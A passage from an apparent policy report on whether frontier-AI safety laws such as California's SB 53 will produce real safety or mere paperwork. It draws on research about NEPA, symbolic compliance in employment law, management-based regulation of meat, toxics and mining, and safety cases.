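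By October 2026, Farber judged in *What's Left of NEPA?* (2026) that the law had been "dramatically weakened" in three years. The court ruling may matter more than the deadlines. Bagley expects time limits to accomplish little, because an official who fears a lawsuit still wants the extra studies. Bagley argues that only reforms that change the risk of judicial review will make much difference. Most of the figures on length and speed predate the ruling, so they aren't yet a test of that prediction.

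### Do the statements change projects?

The best recent evidence that mandatory analyses change decisions concerns public comments. In *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) examined 108 environmental impact statements spanning 22 years and found that comments had led to substantive changes in 62 percent of cases. Agencies changed the project alternatives in 78 cases and credited comments in 69 of those. They changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 cases and credited comments in all of them.

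Complete reversals were rarer, but it is hard to say how rare because the study's abstract gives two different figures. It reports that comments led agencies to a new preferred alternative in 11 percent of cases, but also that comments led to 21 such switches among 104 statements, which is 20 percent.

These results probably overstate the effect. The agencies gave their own reasons for changing their plans, and an agency that expects a lawsuit has good reason to show that it listened. Some of the changes might have happened anyway through ordinary politics. The study also counted changes to plans, which may not have protected any deer or wetlands. Other researchers used automated text analysis to compare draft and final statements for water and energy projects and found no substantive shift in emphasis.

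NEPA may also change a project before anyone writes a full impact statement. If an agency commits to enough protective measures that the remaining harm is no longer significant, it can stop at the shorter assessment. Developers therefore have a reason to choose a less damaging site or design. A study of impact statements misses these cases.

The evidence about agencies' staff and habits is older and rests on case studies. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which had to bring in environmental specialists to do the new analysis. Taylor argued that these specialists gained influence over their engineering colleagues largely because outside groups were watching and could sue.

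### Delay, and who causes it

A lawsuit can delay a project even when the opponents have a weak case. Liscow reports that lawsuits that opponents lose take a median of 18 months. Interest payments and rising prices during that time can make a developer settle or give up.

Defenders of NEPA reply that few decisions reach a court. The Stegner Center at the University of Utah puts the share at 0.5 percent. It also notes that environmental groups win more often than other plaintiffs, which suggests that these groups don't sue merely to cause delay. *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that federal reviews cause most project delays.

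The 0.5 percent figure probably understates the risk for large projects. Only about one review in a hundred is a full impact statement, so 10,000 reviews would include about 100 full statements and lead to 50 lawsuits. If the lawsuits cluster on the biggest projects, as seems likely, the developer of a large pipeline faces a much higher risk than one in 200. Agencies may also be avoiding lawsuits by writing such long documents.

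Bagley concludes that federal permitting substantially hinders building, but concedes that nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Studies of finished projects leave out the ones that developers never proposed, and officials might still carry out many of the same analyses if Congress repealed the permitting laws.

### *The Procedure Fetish* and its critics

Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, had made a broader case against procedure in *The Procedure Fetish* seven years earlier. The article starts from the claim that procedural rules are never neutral, because any rule that makes it harder for the government to act helps whoever benefits from the status quo. Republicans in Congress understood this when they proposed burdening agencies with hearings and extra analysis to hold back regulation. If new procedures would obstruct public protections, Bagley asks, why do liberals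 assume that the existing ones don't?

Lawyers usually answer that procedures make powerful agencies legitimate and keep special interests from capturing them. Bagley thinks both claims are overstated, because procedures serve these goals only indirectly and sometimes make matters worse. In a shorter essay for the Niskanen Center, Bagley adds that such claims can justify almost any procedure, because nobody can prove that relaxing one would not harm an agency's legitimacy. Agencies with fewer legal procedures would still answer to Congress and the president, and would still have internal rules. Bagley wants lawmakers to weigh each procedure's benefits against its drawbacks, and thinks administrative law "could achieve more by doing less". Kovacs (2019) agreed in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, and proposed using the text of the Administrative Procedure Act to determine which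 procedures bind agencies.

The most persuasive reply is about people whom Congress and the president have little reason to notice. *Comments on the Council on Environmental Quality NPRM* (2020), in which a group of law professors opposed an earlier attempt to streamline NEPA, lists informing both government decision-makers and the public among the law's main functions. A family living beside a planned highway has no lobbyist, but the draft statement lets them learn the route, the expected noise and the alternatives while the agency can still change its mind. The agency has to answer their comments, and they can sue if it doesn't. The findings of Stava and colleagues fit this account, since the changes they recorded followed outside comments.

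The reply is more convincing about information than about leverage. Lawsuits are expensive, and Liscow argues that wealthier communities are better at winning changes to projects, according to Brookings' *Reforming permitting to build infrastructure*. Opponents of any project can also threaten delay, including opponents of a solar farm that would replace a coal plant.

Defensive work accounts for so much of the cost that keeping the public draft but dropping the lawsuits could save a lot. But if Taylor is right, agencies listen to their own specialists partly because they could be sued, and without that threat they might reply politely to comments and do nothing more. The dispute over procedure largely depends on how much agencies would still listen without it, and no study settles that.

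### What carries over to AI

Under NEPA, a government agency is responsible for the environmental impact statement, and outsiders see a draft while there is still time to object. Under SB 53, the company that wants to sell the model writes its own assessment and may publish the summary on the day of release. SB 53 has no equivalent to the public comments that provide the best evidence of NEPA's influence. Any effect on the release has to come from inside the company, or from fear of how customers and the press will react afterward.

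Bagley's main complaint doesn't transfer easily either, because it is about procedures that hamper a government trying to protect the public, whereas SB 53 puts duties on private companies. If those duties delayed a release, people who worry about frontier models might see the delay as a benefit. But the duties would also delay useful models, as NEPA delays solar farms.

AI companies face a different legal risk from agencies. Almost anyone affected by a project can sue over gaps in an impact statement, so agencies write too much. Under SB 53, only the state can seek penalties, and it can punish false statements and broken promises but not thin analysis alone. A company's lawyers so have little reason to ask for a longer analysis of a risk such as biological weapons. Defensive paperwork about AI is more likely to be vague than long, and page limits would not make it less vague.

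Under NEPA and SB 53, a bad finding alone does not require an agency or company to act. Other statutes sometimes prohibit what NEPA allows. The Endangered Species Act, for example, bars agencies from jeopardizing a listed species. A judge can also block a project until the agency completes its NEPA paperwork, though *Seven County* makes that less likely. SB 53 has no equivalent pause, but it can be stricter than NEPA in one respect, because it holds a company to any promise in its framework to withhold a dangerous model. Without such a promise, the company can publish an accurate and alarming summary and release the model the same day.

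## How does a safety duty turn into paperwork inside a company?

The effect of SB 53 therefore depends largely on what people inside the company do with the documents. Sociologists and safety researchers have studied that question in other fields for about fifty years. They describe how a company that sincerely tries to obey a vague law can end up with a department that produces meaningless records, without anyone intending it.

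Most of the evidence comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate by race or sex but left them to work out how to show they were complying. Companies responded with equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures, written policies and training, and researchers have since studied which of these made any difference.

### Why companies add structures that don't fit the work

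Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organization's formal structure (its departments, job titles, policies and programs) from the work people do day to day. They argued that organizations often adopt a structure because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as something every responsible organization has, whereas earlier theorists had assumed that the structure exists to coordinate the work. For example, a factory with no safety department looks negligent even if nobody there gets hurt.

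Structures adopted for this reason often suit the work badly, since a general rule can't anticipate every case. Managers could refuse to follow the rule and lose the support that came with it, or admit to ignoring it and look dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations usually keep the structure and let the work go on separately, which they called decoupling. Managers then have a reason not to inspect closely, because an inspection would only put the mismatch on record. They also replace goals that are hard to demonstrate with easier ones. Meyer and Rowan write that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Outsiders such as accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies tend to accept credentials at face value, which is easier than finding out how well the work is going.

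The paper is theoretical, with illustrations but no measurements. Its most useful point for safety rules is that decoupling can happen without anyone being cynical. People assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and on most days that assumption lets everyone get on with the work.

### Who decides what the duty means

Suppose an AI developer's framework promises to assess whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Somebody has to decide what counts as an assessment. Chemists could spend a month trying to get useful help from the model, or staff could spend an afternoon running a standard set of questions on it. A compliance officer who will be held responsible if the record is missing on launch day has good reason to choose the questions. The compliance office then writes that choice into company procedure, and next year's staff assume that following the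 procedure fulfills the duty.

Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), compares laws of this kind to incomplete contracts, whose gaps the parties fill in later. Companies fill the gaps in these laws with help from lawyers, ethics consultants and personnel staff, all of whom have a stake in the outcome. Consultants, for example, benefit when companies adopt a program they sell. Krawiec cites interviews in which personnel managers reported receiving up to thirty brochures a week from diversity specialists.

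In fields from securities to health care, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance system. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, a failure to prevent the offense doesn't by itself prove that the system was ineffective. After an offense, a judge can easily check that a code of conduct and a training course existed, but can hardly tell whether they prevented any violations. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore set up the visible parts of a compliance system and keep breaking the law.

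Krawiec accepts that most managers sincerely want to prevent lawbreaking. But honest companies have to adopt the same compliance programs as dishonest ones, because any large organization will have a violation sooner or later and courts treat companies without a program harshly. An outsider therefore can't learn much about a company's honesty from the fact that it has a program. Krawiec found little evidence that such programs reduced misconduct and some evidence that they didn't, though companies differ so much in what they put into their programs that some may work even if the average one doesn't.

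### How judges came to accept the structure as proof

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It measured how often judges treated an employer's grievance procedure, evaluation system or anti-harassment policy as a sign that the employer had not discriminated. Judges did this increasingly over the period, and were most likely to do it when the employee had little clout and when the legal claim depended on something about the organization that nobody could observe directly.

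In a process researchers call legal endogeneity, personnel staff and lawyers first come to see a policy as evidence of compliance, and judges eventually adopt the same view. The companies subject to the law therefore help decide what it means. Lauren Edelman calls the companies' part in this symbolic compliance, in which an employer sets up visible policies and offices that signal obedience, whatever their effect.

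*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined how this affected court results, using opinions from the first 35 years after the 1964 act. Employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on a company's structures without examining them. Some of that gap may come from judges who had already decided for the employer and mentioned the policy as another reason. Still, the study gives companies' lawyers a good argument for having a policy but not for checking whether it works.

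In employment cases, courts rewarded companies simply for having a procedure. Nearly the reverse happened in environmental review, where judges kept finding fault with agencies' documents, which pushed agencies to write ever longer ones.

### From the risk to the record

Once regulators or courts accept records as proof, managers have a reason to spend their time on the records. The best-known account of this change is *The Audit Society* (1997) by Power, an accounting scholar. The book describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, which spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argued that organizations rearrange their work so that an auditor can check it, which sometimes harms the work itself. Power (2000) later conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that the explosion might turn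 out to be mainly British.

Power later extended the argument to risk management. According to a summary written for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, firms before the 2008 financial crisis gave more attention to risks that were easy to audit than to complex ones, and each looked only at itself, ignoring the danger that one firm's failure would bring down others. Similarly, an AI developer can document its model's score on a chemistry test far more easily than how thousands of its agents might behave together.

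In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", meaning activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments and audits, from "the safety of work", meaning the prevention of injury at work. Prevention is extremely hard to demonstrate, so companies present evidence of safety work instead. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance for managers, clients and regulators. Companies still need it, because without it they could not convince anyone that they were doing enough.

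Regulators contribute to the paperwork, as Rae and Provan told Australian workplace inspectors in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (2020). An inspector who wants to see a crew repairing water pipes by the roadside may have to phone the supervisor for the location, which alerts the crew to the visit. Paperwork is much easier to inspect, so contractors write a method statement for each job, expecting an inspector or client to ask for it. Rae called such activities "pointing away from the point of risk". Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store.

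Managers who check every departure from the written method also learn less about what goes wrong. Workers at one company told Provan, "We will only ever report things that we can't hide." Similarly, engineers at an AI developer might leave odd test results out of the written assessment, because anything in it could delay the launch.

Safety staff may not be able to resist. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that the professionals they studied concentrated on administration and on demonstrating safety to others. Many could not explain the purpose of their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. None of this research compares injury rates with and without the paperwork. Rae acknowledged that some safety work makes a big difference, but said it is hard to know which.

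### Which structures worked in 708 workplaces

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, tested this for diversity programs, which companies often adopted partly to defend themselves in court. Large and medium-sized private employers report the race and sex of their workforce to the federal government every year. The study combined these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each workplace had introduced each of seven programs.

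They compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program, adjusting for national trends and for changes such as workforce growth. The table shows the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. A dash means the result was not statistically distinguishable from no change.

| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
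| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Mentoring | – | +24% | – |
| Networking groups | +8% | – | −9% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |

The first three programs made some person or group responsible for results, and only they raised the odds for more than one group without lowering them for another. A committee brought people from several departments together to look for causes and monitor progress. Training and ratings were meant to change how individual managers thought or behaved, and they did worst. Yet by 2002, 39 percent of the workplaces had adopted training, while fewer than 20 percent had a committee and 11 percent had full-time staff.

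Training did better where somebody was also responsible for diversity, though the benefit went mainly to white women. Among companies without federal contracts, the odds fell by about 9 percent for white women and 11 percent for black women after training began. Among federal contractors, they rose by about 11 percent for white women and 9 percent for black men. Kalev and colleagues think the difference arose because contractors typically had to put someone in charge of compliance.

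The gains were modest in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women went from 1.4 to 1.8 percent of managers. The federal reports put nearly everyone above first-line supervisor in one category, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone reached the top. Companies chose their own programs, so other changes made at the same time as a committee may explain the gains. The results held up when the researchers looked only at companies that eventually adopted a given program, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

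Affirmative action plans are the closest parallel to the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. From 1971 until President Trump ended the requirement in 2025, federal contractors had to write their own plans, with yearly reviews of their workforce, goals and timetables. They also had to name an official with authority, resources and access to top management. These self-written plans produced real results, though smaller ones than committees did.

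Kalev and colleagues cite the economist Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 contractors, in which employers set wildly optimistic goals in these plans for hiring women and black men. Virtually no employer met its goals, but those with higher goals made more progress. Contractors could safely aim too high, whereas an AI developer that does so in its SB 53 framework risks a fine.

### When symbolic structures became real

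Some researchers think a structure adopted for show can acquire substance. Meyer and Rowan allowed for this in their original paper, arguing that people who publicly commit to a policy often then make things work behind the scenes, partly to avoid embarrassment. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse in the long run. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, similarly argues that maintaining an audit trail trains people to keep producing auditable accounts, which may add value as well as destroy it.

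Employment research gives some idea of when a compliance office makes a difference. In a 1999 study, Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity directly, but did so indirectly by expanding programs to recruit women and minorities.

Outside checks also mattered. Kalev and colleagues found that signing a federal contract, which brought a company under the affirmative action rules, did not by itself increase diversity among managers. But after a federal compliance review, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 percent for both white women and black men. Only 32 percent of the contractors studied were ever reviewed. Discrimination lawsuits raised the odds for all three groups studied, so the courts that deferred to company policies also gave some employers a reason to change.

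A company's initial enthusiasm seems to have mattered less. Programs at the first companies to adopt them, which might be expected to be the most committed, worked no better than those at later adopters. This is encouraging for supporters of legislation because it suggests that reluctant companies can also get results if they put someone in charge and somebody checks.

### What predicts drift, and what AI developers face

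Across this research, a duty is most likely to turn into paperwork when nobody can easily observe the outcome, when the duty is vague, when following it properly costs money, and when the law rewards a company for having the document. AI developers clearly face the first three conditions.

A construction firm can track its safety by counting injuries, but the harms that SB 53 covers are so rare that a careless developer and a careful one will usually have the same record. Developers can measure a model's capabilities, which helps, but testing its chemistry knowledge doesn't show whether the company's safeguards would stop a determined user.

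SB 53's ten subjects leave companies plenty of room for vague answers. A month of further testing can lose a company customers to a rival, and the people responsible for the launch will usually outrank those responsible for the assessment. If Provan and colleagues' findings hold in AI companies, safety staff will lose many arguments over delaying a launch unless they have authority over releases. SB 53 requires companies to describe their internal governance, but it doesn't require them to give safety staff that authority.

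The legal reward is weaker for now. Under SB 53, having a framework doesn't shield a company from lawsuits over harm, though in the EU signing the code of practice helps a company show compliance. American courts could create a similar reward without any new law. If a victim sued a developer for negligence, the developer would offer its framework and assessments as evidence of care. The judge would have to rule on something hard to observe, and judges in the employment cases deferred most on such questions.

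The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 resemble the federal compliance reviews that changed employers' behavior. But the officials who did those reviews could look up how many women and black people a company had promoted since the year before. Illinois auditors will have no comparable number and will have to judge from the company's own records whether it followed its plan.

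## When have rules about process reduced harm?

Regulators in other fields have also lacked a reliable measure of safety to check. From about 1990, American food, chemical and pollution regulators began requiring firms to analyze their own hazards and write plans for controlling them. Some of these rules were followed by cleaner meat and lower pollution. Under others, inspectors found firms' plans badly incomplete. Under a similar system at an Australian mine, workers filled in their safety forms at home.

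### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. Suppose a factory uses a toxic solvent. A technology-based rule requires the factory to install a specific filter. A performance-based rule limits how much solvent it may release and leaves the method to the factory. A management-based rule requires it to find out where the solvent escapes, write a plan for using less, and keep records.

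The filter rule works if most factories are alike and their equipment changes slowly, because one filter then suits nearly all of them. The limit on releases works if officials can measure them cheaply and accurately. When neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for the planning rule, because the firm knows its own equipment better than any inspector does.

The planning rule can also lead a firm to savings it would not have looked for. A manager who expects a study of solvent losses to cost $50,000 and save $40,000 on average won't order it. If the law requires the study anyway and it finds a large saving, the manager will probably act on the finding without being told to.

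How much the law has to require therefore depends on how far the firm's interests match the public's.

| Would the firm plan without a law? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law needs to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They also show why requiring firms only to carry out their plans can backfire. If a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a $1 million saving, planning is worth $100,000 to it on average. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a fix that helps only the public, and the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it, planning costs the firm $100,000 on average, so it would rather not plan. A firm that does plan has a reason to hide what it finds,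 so officials have to be able to inspect the planning too.

### Where frontier AI fits, and where it doesn't

Frontier AI meets the first condition for management-based rules because officials can't measure a developer's safety by counting catastrophes. It meets the second because the technology changes so fast that a required safeguard may soon be obsolete. But the few developers build general-purpose models by broadly similar methods, so the case against prescribing safeguards rests more on the speed of change than on differences between companies.

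The small number of companies also makes close oversight more affordable. The federal workplace-safety rule on hazardous chemicals covers more than 25,000 facilities, too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. Canada approves fish processors' food-safety plans before use, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks them afterward, a difference Coglianese and Lazer attribute to the FDA's smaller resources. California could probably afford to review every large developer's safety framework, but SB 53 doesn't require approval.

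The fit is worse on incentives. A developer has reasons to avoid a disaster, much as a meat packer has reasons not to poison its customers. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that to other people. Delaying a release also hurts the company immediately, especially if a rival doesn't delay. Severe AI risks therefore belong mostly in the last row of the table, where the state has to check both the plan and how the company carries it out. Where officials can't evaluate the planning, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to write the plans that cost them least.

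Management-based rules also assume that a firm understands its hazards or can find out. A meat packer knows how bacteria get into ground beef, whereas a developer may not know why its model misbehaves. Requiring developers to analyze their hazards could still help by exposing that ignorance, if the people writing the analysis are willing to admit it.

### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace them through the plant, look for ways to use less, and have a state-authorized planner certify the resulting plan. Firms don't have to follow their plans, and the public doesn't see them. The state assumed that firms would adopt the changes that saved them money. In a 1997 survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

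Massachusetts credited the law with at least part of a 41 percent fall in toxic chemical use between 1990 and 1999 and an 87 percent fall in toxic emissions. But many other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average, so the state's own figures don't show how much the planning achieved.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared toxic releases at about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them covered by planning laws in fourteen states. Releases fell more at the covered plants. An earlier version of the research, summarized by Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds per facility.

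States that passed planning laws may have been unusual to begin with. Speir's *Book Review* of a 2006 collection on such programs notes that releases in those states were already lower before the laws took effect, and concludes that this undermines any claim that the laws caused the decline. That conclusion is too strong, because a lower starting point would badly distort a comparison of how much plants released but matters less in a comparison of how much their releases fell. Still, those states may have had stronger public concern about pollution, which would have pushed releases down faster even without the laws.

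The data have weaknesses too, because plants report their own releases and only plants above certain thresholds have to report. *What Do We Really Know* (2008) examines how such thresholds affect conclusions drawn from the Massachusetts data. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from just above the threshold to just below it disappears from the records, as if it had stopped using the chemical. The state gives a similar warning in MassDEP's *2024 Toxics Use Reduction Information Release*, which covers only facilities in certain industries with at least ten full-time employees.

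*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention plans, concludes that closer monitoring could also raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Similarly, a rise in AI incident reports after New York's law takes effect could mean more accidents or more candid reporting.

### Finding the weak points in a meat plant

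Federal meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which can't detect *Salmonella*. Laboratory tests can, but meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points.

A food plant first draws a flow chart of its process and lists what could go wrong at each step. It then identifies the steps, such as cooking, where it can remove or reduce a hazard, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. Staff monitor the limits and record the readings. If a reading is outside a limit, the plant has to find the cause, prevent a recurrence and keep the affected food off the market. The plant chooses its own limits, and officials don't approve the plan in advance.

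After the rule took effect, the department found *Salmonella* between 10 and 60 percent less often than before, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven types of bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these are simple before-and-after comparisons. The department had introduced its own tests and limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* alongside the planning rule, so some of the improvement may have come from a performance standard.

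Compliance with the planning rule was poor at first. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, usually because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Either incomplete analyses still prompted useful changes, or something else, such as the testing, made the meat cleaner. If officials picked plants that already worried them, violations would have been less common across the industry than in these 47.

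Inspection was a weak point even though the department had staff in every plant. Those inspectors could see whether workers followed a plan but often lacked the training to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Coglianese and Lazer saw a danger that plants would have to keep old plans until a reviewer got to them, or would use each new plan for years before anyone checked it. Approving plans in advance can reduce box-checking but cause ossification. For AI frameworks, the danger of ossification depends on whether a review takes weeks or years.

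The FDA had fewer inspectors for seafood than the Department of Agriculture had for meat. It visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. In about half of the visits that line was idle, so inspectors could check only paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it. Sanitary practices did improve, but the FDA had not tracked bacteria in seafood as the Department of Agriculture had in meat.

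The evidence on chemical accidents is weaker. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace-safety rule dates only from 1992 and the EPA's version from 1996. According to Speir's review, the EPA rule's effect on safety was still an open question, although researchers had learned from the rule's accident reports, for example, that plants whose parent companies carried more debt had more accidents.

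### Which firms keep their promises

The EPA also ran a program for facilities that promised to police themselves. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School and Jodi Short, a law professor, found that the number of abnormal events causing toxic pollution fell on average at facilities that made this promise. The evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records, and those with a history of violations showed no such improvement.

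Facilities chose whether to join, so some of the benefit may come from the kind of manager who volunteers. The difference between the two groups is still informative because both made the same promise, and that promise was associated with better results mainly at the facilities that needed it least.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, then asked when facilities follow through on promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records again followed through less often. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's willingness to do the right thing but can't replace enforcement.

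The earlier study that Government Executive described also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, but again the evidence was strong only for those with clean records. Rewarding a good record this way is sensible, but an AI regulator that gave lighter oversight to any company with an impressive framework, whatever its record, would remove one of the conditions under which companies tend to keep such promises.

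Management attitudes matter as well. Robert Kagan and colleagues studied fourteen pulp mills and classified their managers by interview before looking at the pollution data. Mills run by the most committed managers released between a quarter and a third as much of the main water pollutants as mills run by those who complied reluctantly. But over time, the industry's largest gains came from governments periodically tightening the standards rather than from good managers. Even the most committed managers seldom moved far ahead of competitors, because of the cost.

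### One company's rules at different mines

In Australian mining, the same safety management system can work very differently within one company. For *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) visited 13 mines belonging to two companies and interviewed 151 people there and 12 at the companies' head offices. By then, two of Australia's three mining jurisdictions required safety management systems by law.

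One company, called Minerals Inc in the study, had invested heavily in safety, with company-wide standards, audits, an electronic database and a program in which staff observed one another's behavior. Its injury record improved steadily and some of its mines won awards. Yet among the five mines studied, the worst performed twice as badly as the best under identical standards. The researchers deliberately included strong and weak mines, which makes the gap look larger than it would in a random sample. Their ranking also combined injuries with audit scores, so neglecting the system would itself worsen a mine's score.

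At the weaker mines, workers assumed safety initiatives were there to protect management, and some avoided reporting incidents for fear of punishment. The lowest-ranking supervisors, who had come up from the crews and spent their shifts underground with them, had to apply the rules to their friends. Several described being humiliated by their bosses for putting safety ahead of production, and they learned to do the minimum. Some middle managers let overdue safety tasks pile up because they saw the system as extra work or as a way to control them.

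The second company had long let each mine run its own affairs and was only beginning to impose common standards. Its mines distrusted head office, and one corporate leader admitted, "I do not have a head for safety management systems".

Miners at one site had to fill in a safety analysis card at the start of every shift and before each new job. The card was meant to make them stop and look for hazards, but many took home a week's worth and completed them in advance, which an auditor counting cards would not have noticed. Some workers said managers got angry if they took the time to fill in cards during the shift.

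Managers at the best mines answered complaints promptly, even if only to explain why they would do nothing, and gave workers a say in designing the procedures. One manager shut down the mine, at great expense, to fix a safety problem. At another mine, workers welcomed an observation program that miners elsewhere resented, mainly because a respected group of their coworkers had helped introduce it.

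Gunningham and Sinclair argue that heavy surveillance by head office can deepen distrust and encourage empty compliance. Short and Toffel found that close monitoring helped, but the EPA was watching whole facilities, while the mining companies were watching individual workers and supervisors, who could be blamed for what they recorded. The equivalent of the best mines would be an AI company where an engineer who reports a worrying test result can count on support from above, and has seen a launch delayed for such a reason. An outside inspector could ask for examples of such support and delays.

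### Why the benefits of planning fade

The advantage of plants covered by the state planning laws faded about six years after a law took effect. Planners may have started copying out last year's document and changing the date. Plants could also have run out of cheap fixes. A first study might find a leaking valve, a solvent ordered in excess and a cleaning step where water works just as well, but by the fourth there may be nothing left that saves money. Plants outside the laws may also have caught up as the same fixes spread through their industries.

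These explanations predict different outcomes inside the plant. If the cheap fixes ran out, repairs last and releases stay low but stop falling. If staff gradually stopped using the plans, leaks return unnoticed and nobody spots the savings that new equipment makes possible. It is hard to tell which happened from records of pounds released, because they don't show whether anybody used the plans.

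Related research gives some support to the cheap-fixes explanation. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 manufacturing facilities and found that those whose customers required an environmental management system reported more progress on energy use, recycling, spills and leaks, which plant managers can improve directly. They reported little extra progress on air and water pollution, where improvement usually needs new equipment and a decision at head office. The results are self-reported, so managers' enthusiasm for the new system may have biased them.

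A voluntary EPA program for metal finishers had similar limits. Some small shops learned to save money by wasting less water and metal, but much of the improvement the program claimed had happened before it began. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies can produce real gains, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for society to rely mainly on these strategies for environmental protection.

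Some participants at the conference where researchers presented these findings had expected the benefits of planning to grow as information reached the engineers designing the next product or process. The six-year fade is evidence against this, at least for laws that require only a plan. Once firms have made the profitable changes, further progress needs a stricter standard or a duty to act on findings even when doing so costs money. If the plans have become a formality, inspectors need to look at how firms produce them.

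AI developers are less likely than factories to run out of cheap fixes soon, because each new model brings new abilities and new ways to fail. A factory whose machines haven't changed may have good reason to change nothing after its tenth plan. But if an AI developer's assessments stop leading to changes in its tests or safeguards while its models keep getting more capable, the process has more likely drifted into box-checking.

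## What does a safety case add, and how does it fail?

Under the planning laws, firms had to find their hazards and write plans for controlling them. A company that writes a safety case must also argue, with evidence, that the result is safe enough. British regulators have demanded such arguments from dangerous industries for decades. Their regime for oil platforms is respected, but a British air force plane exploded about eighteen months after officials finished its safety case.

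### Claims, evidence and doubts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a less than one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the system. The arguments break the objective into smaller claims, and evidence such as test results supports those claims. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top.

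A good safety case also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

A developer meets SB 53's main safety duty by following its own framework, but a safety case would also require the developer to explain why a model below the framework's danger thresholds is safe enough to release.

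### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a small model and needs to show that the model can't give serious help with a cyberattack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue this. It separates familiar kinds of attack, which a developer can test for in advance, from new kinds, which a developer can only watch for after release.

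For familiar attacks, the developer picks the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In one scenario, a novice tries to find and exploit a flaw in a water company's software. "Serious help" means raising the novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

The developer can't test this on a real water company, so it uses puzzles in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. Suppose novices with only a search engine solve 10 of 100 puzzles, apprentices solve 40, and novices with the model solve 15. The developer concludes that the model doesn't turn novices into apprentices, but that conclusion depends on several other claims.

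| Claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer considered the attacks that matter most | Past incidents; outside experts' review of the list | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The puzzles measure skills that real attackers need | Expert judgment; trials with people of known skill | Staff under pressure to launch may choose puzzles the model fails |
| Novices with the model score far below apprentices | Results of the trial | Volunteers may try less hard than criminals |
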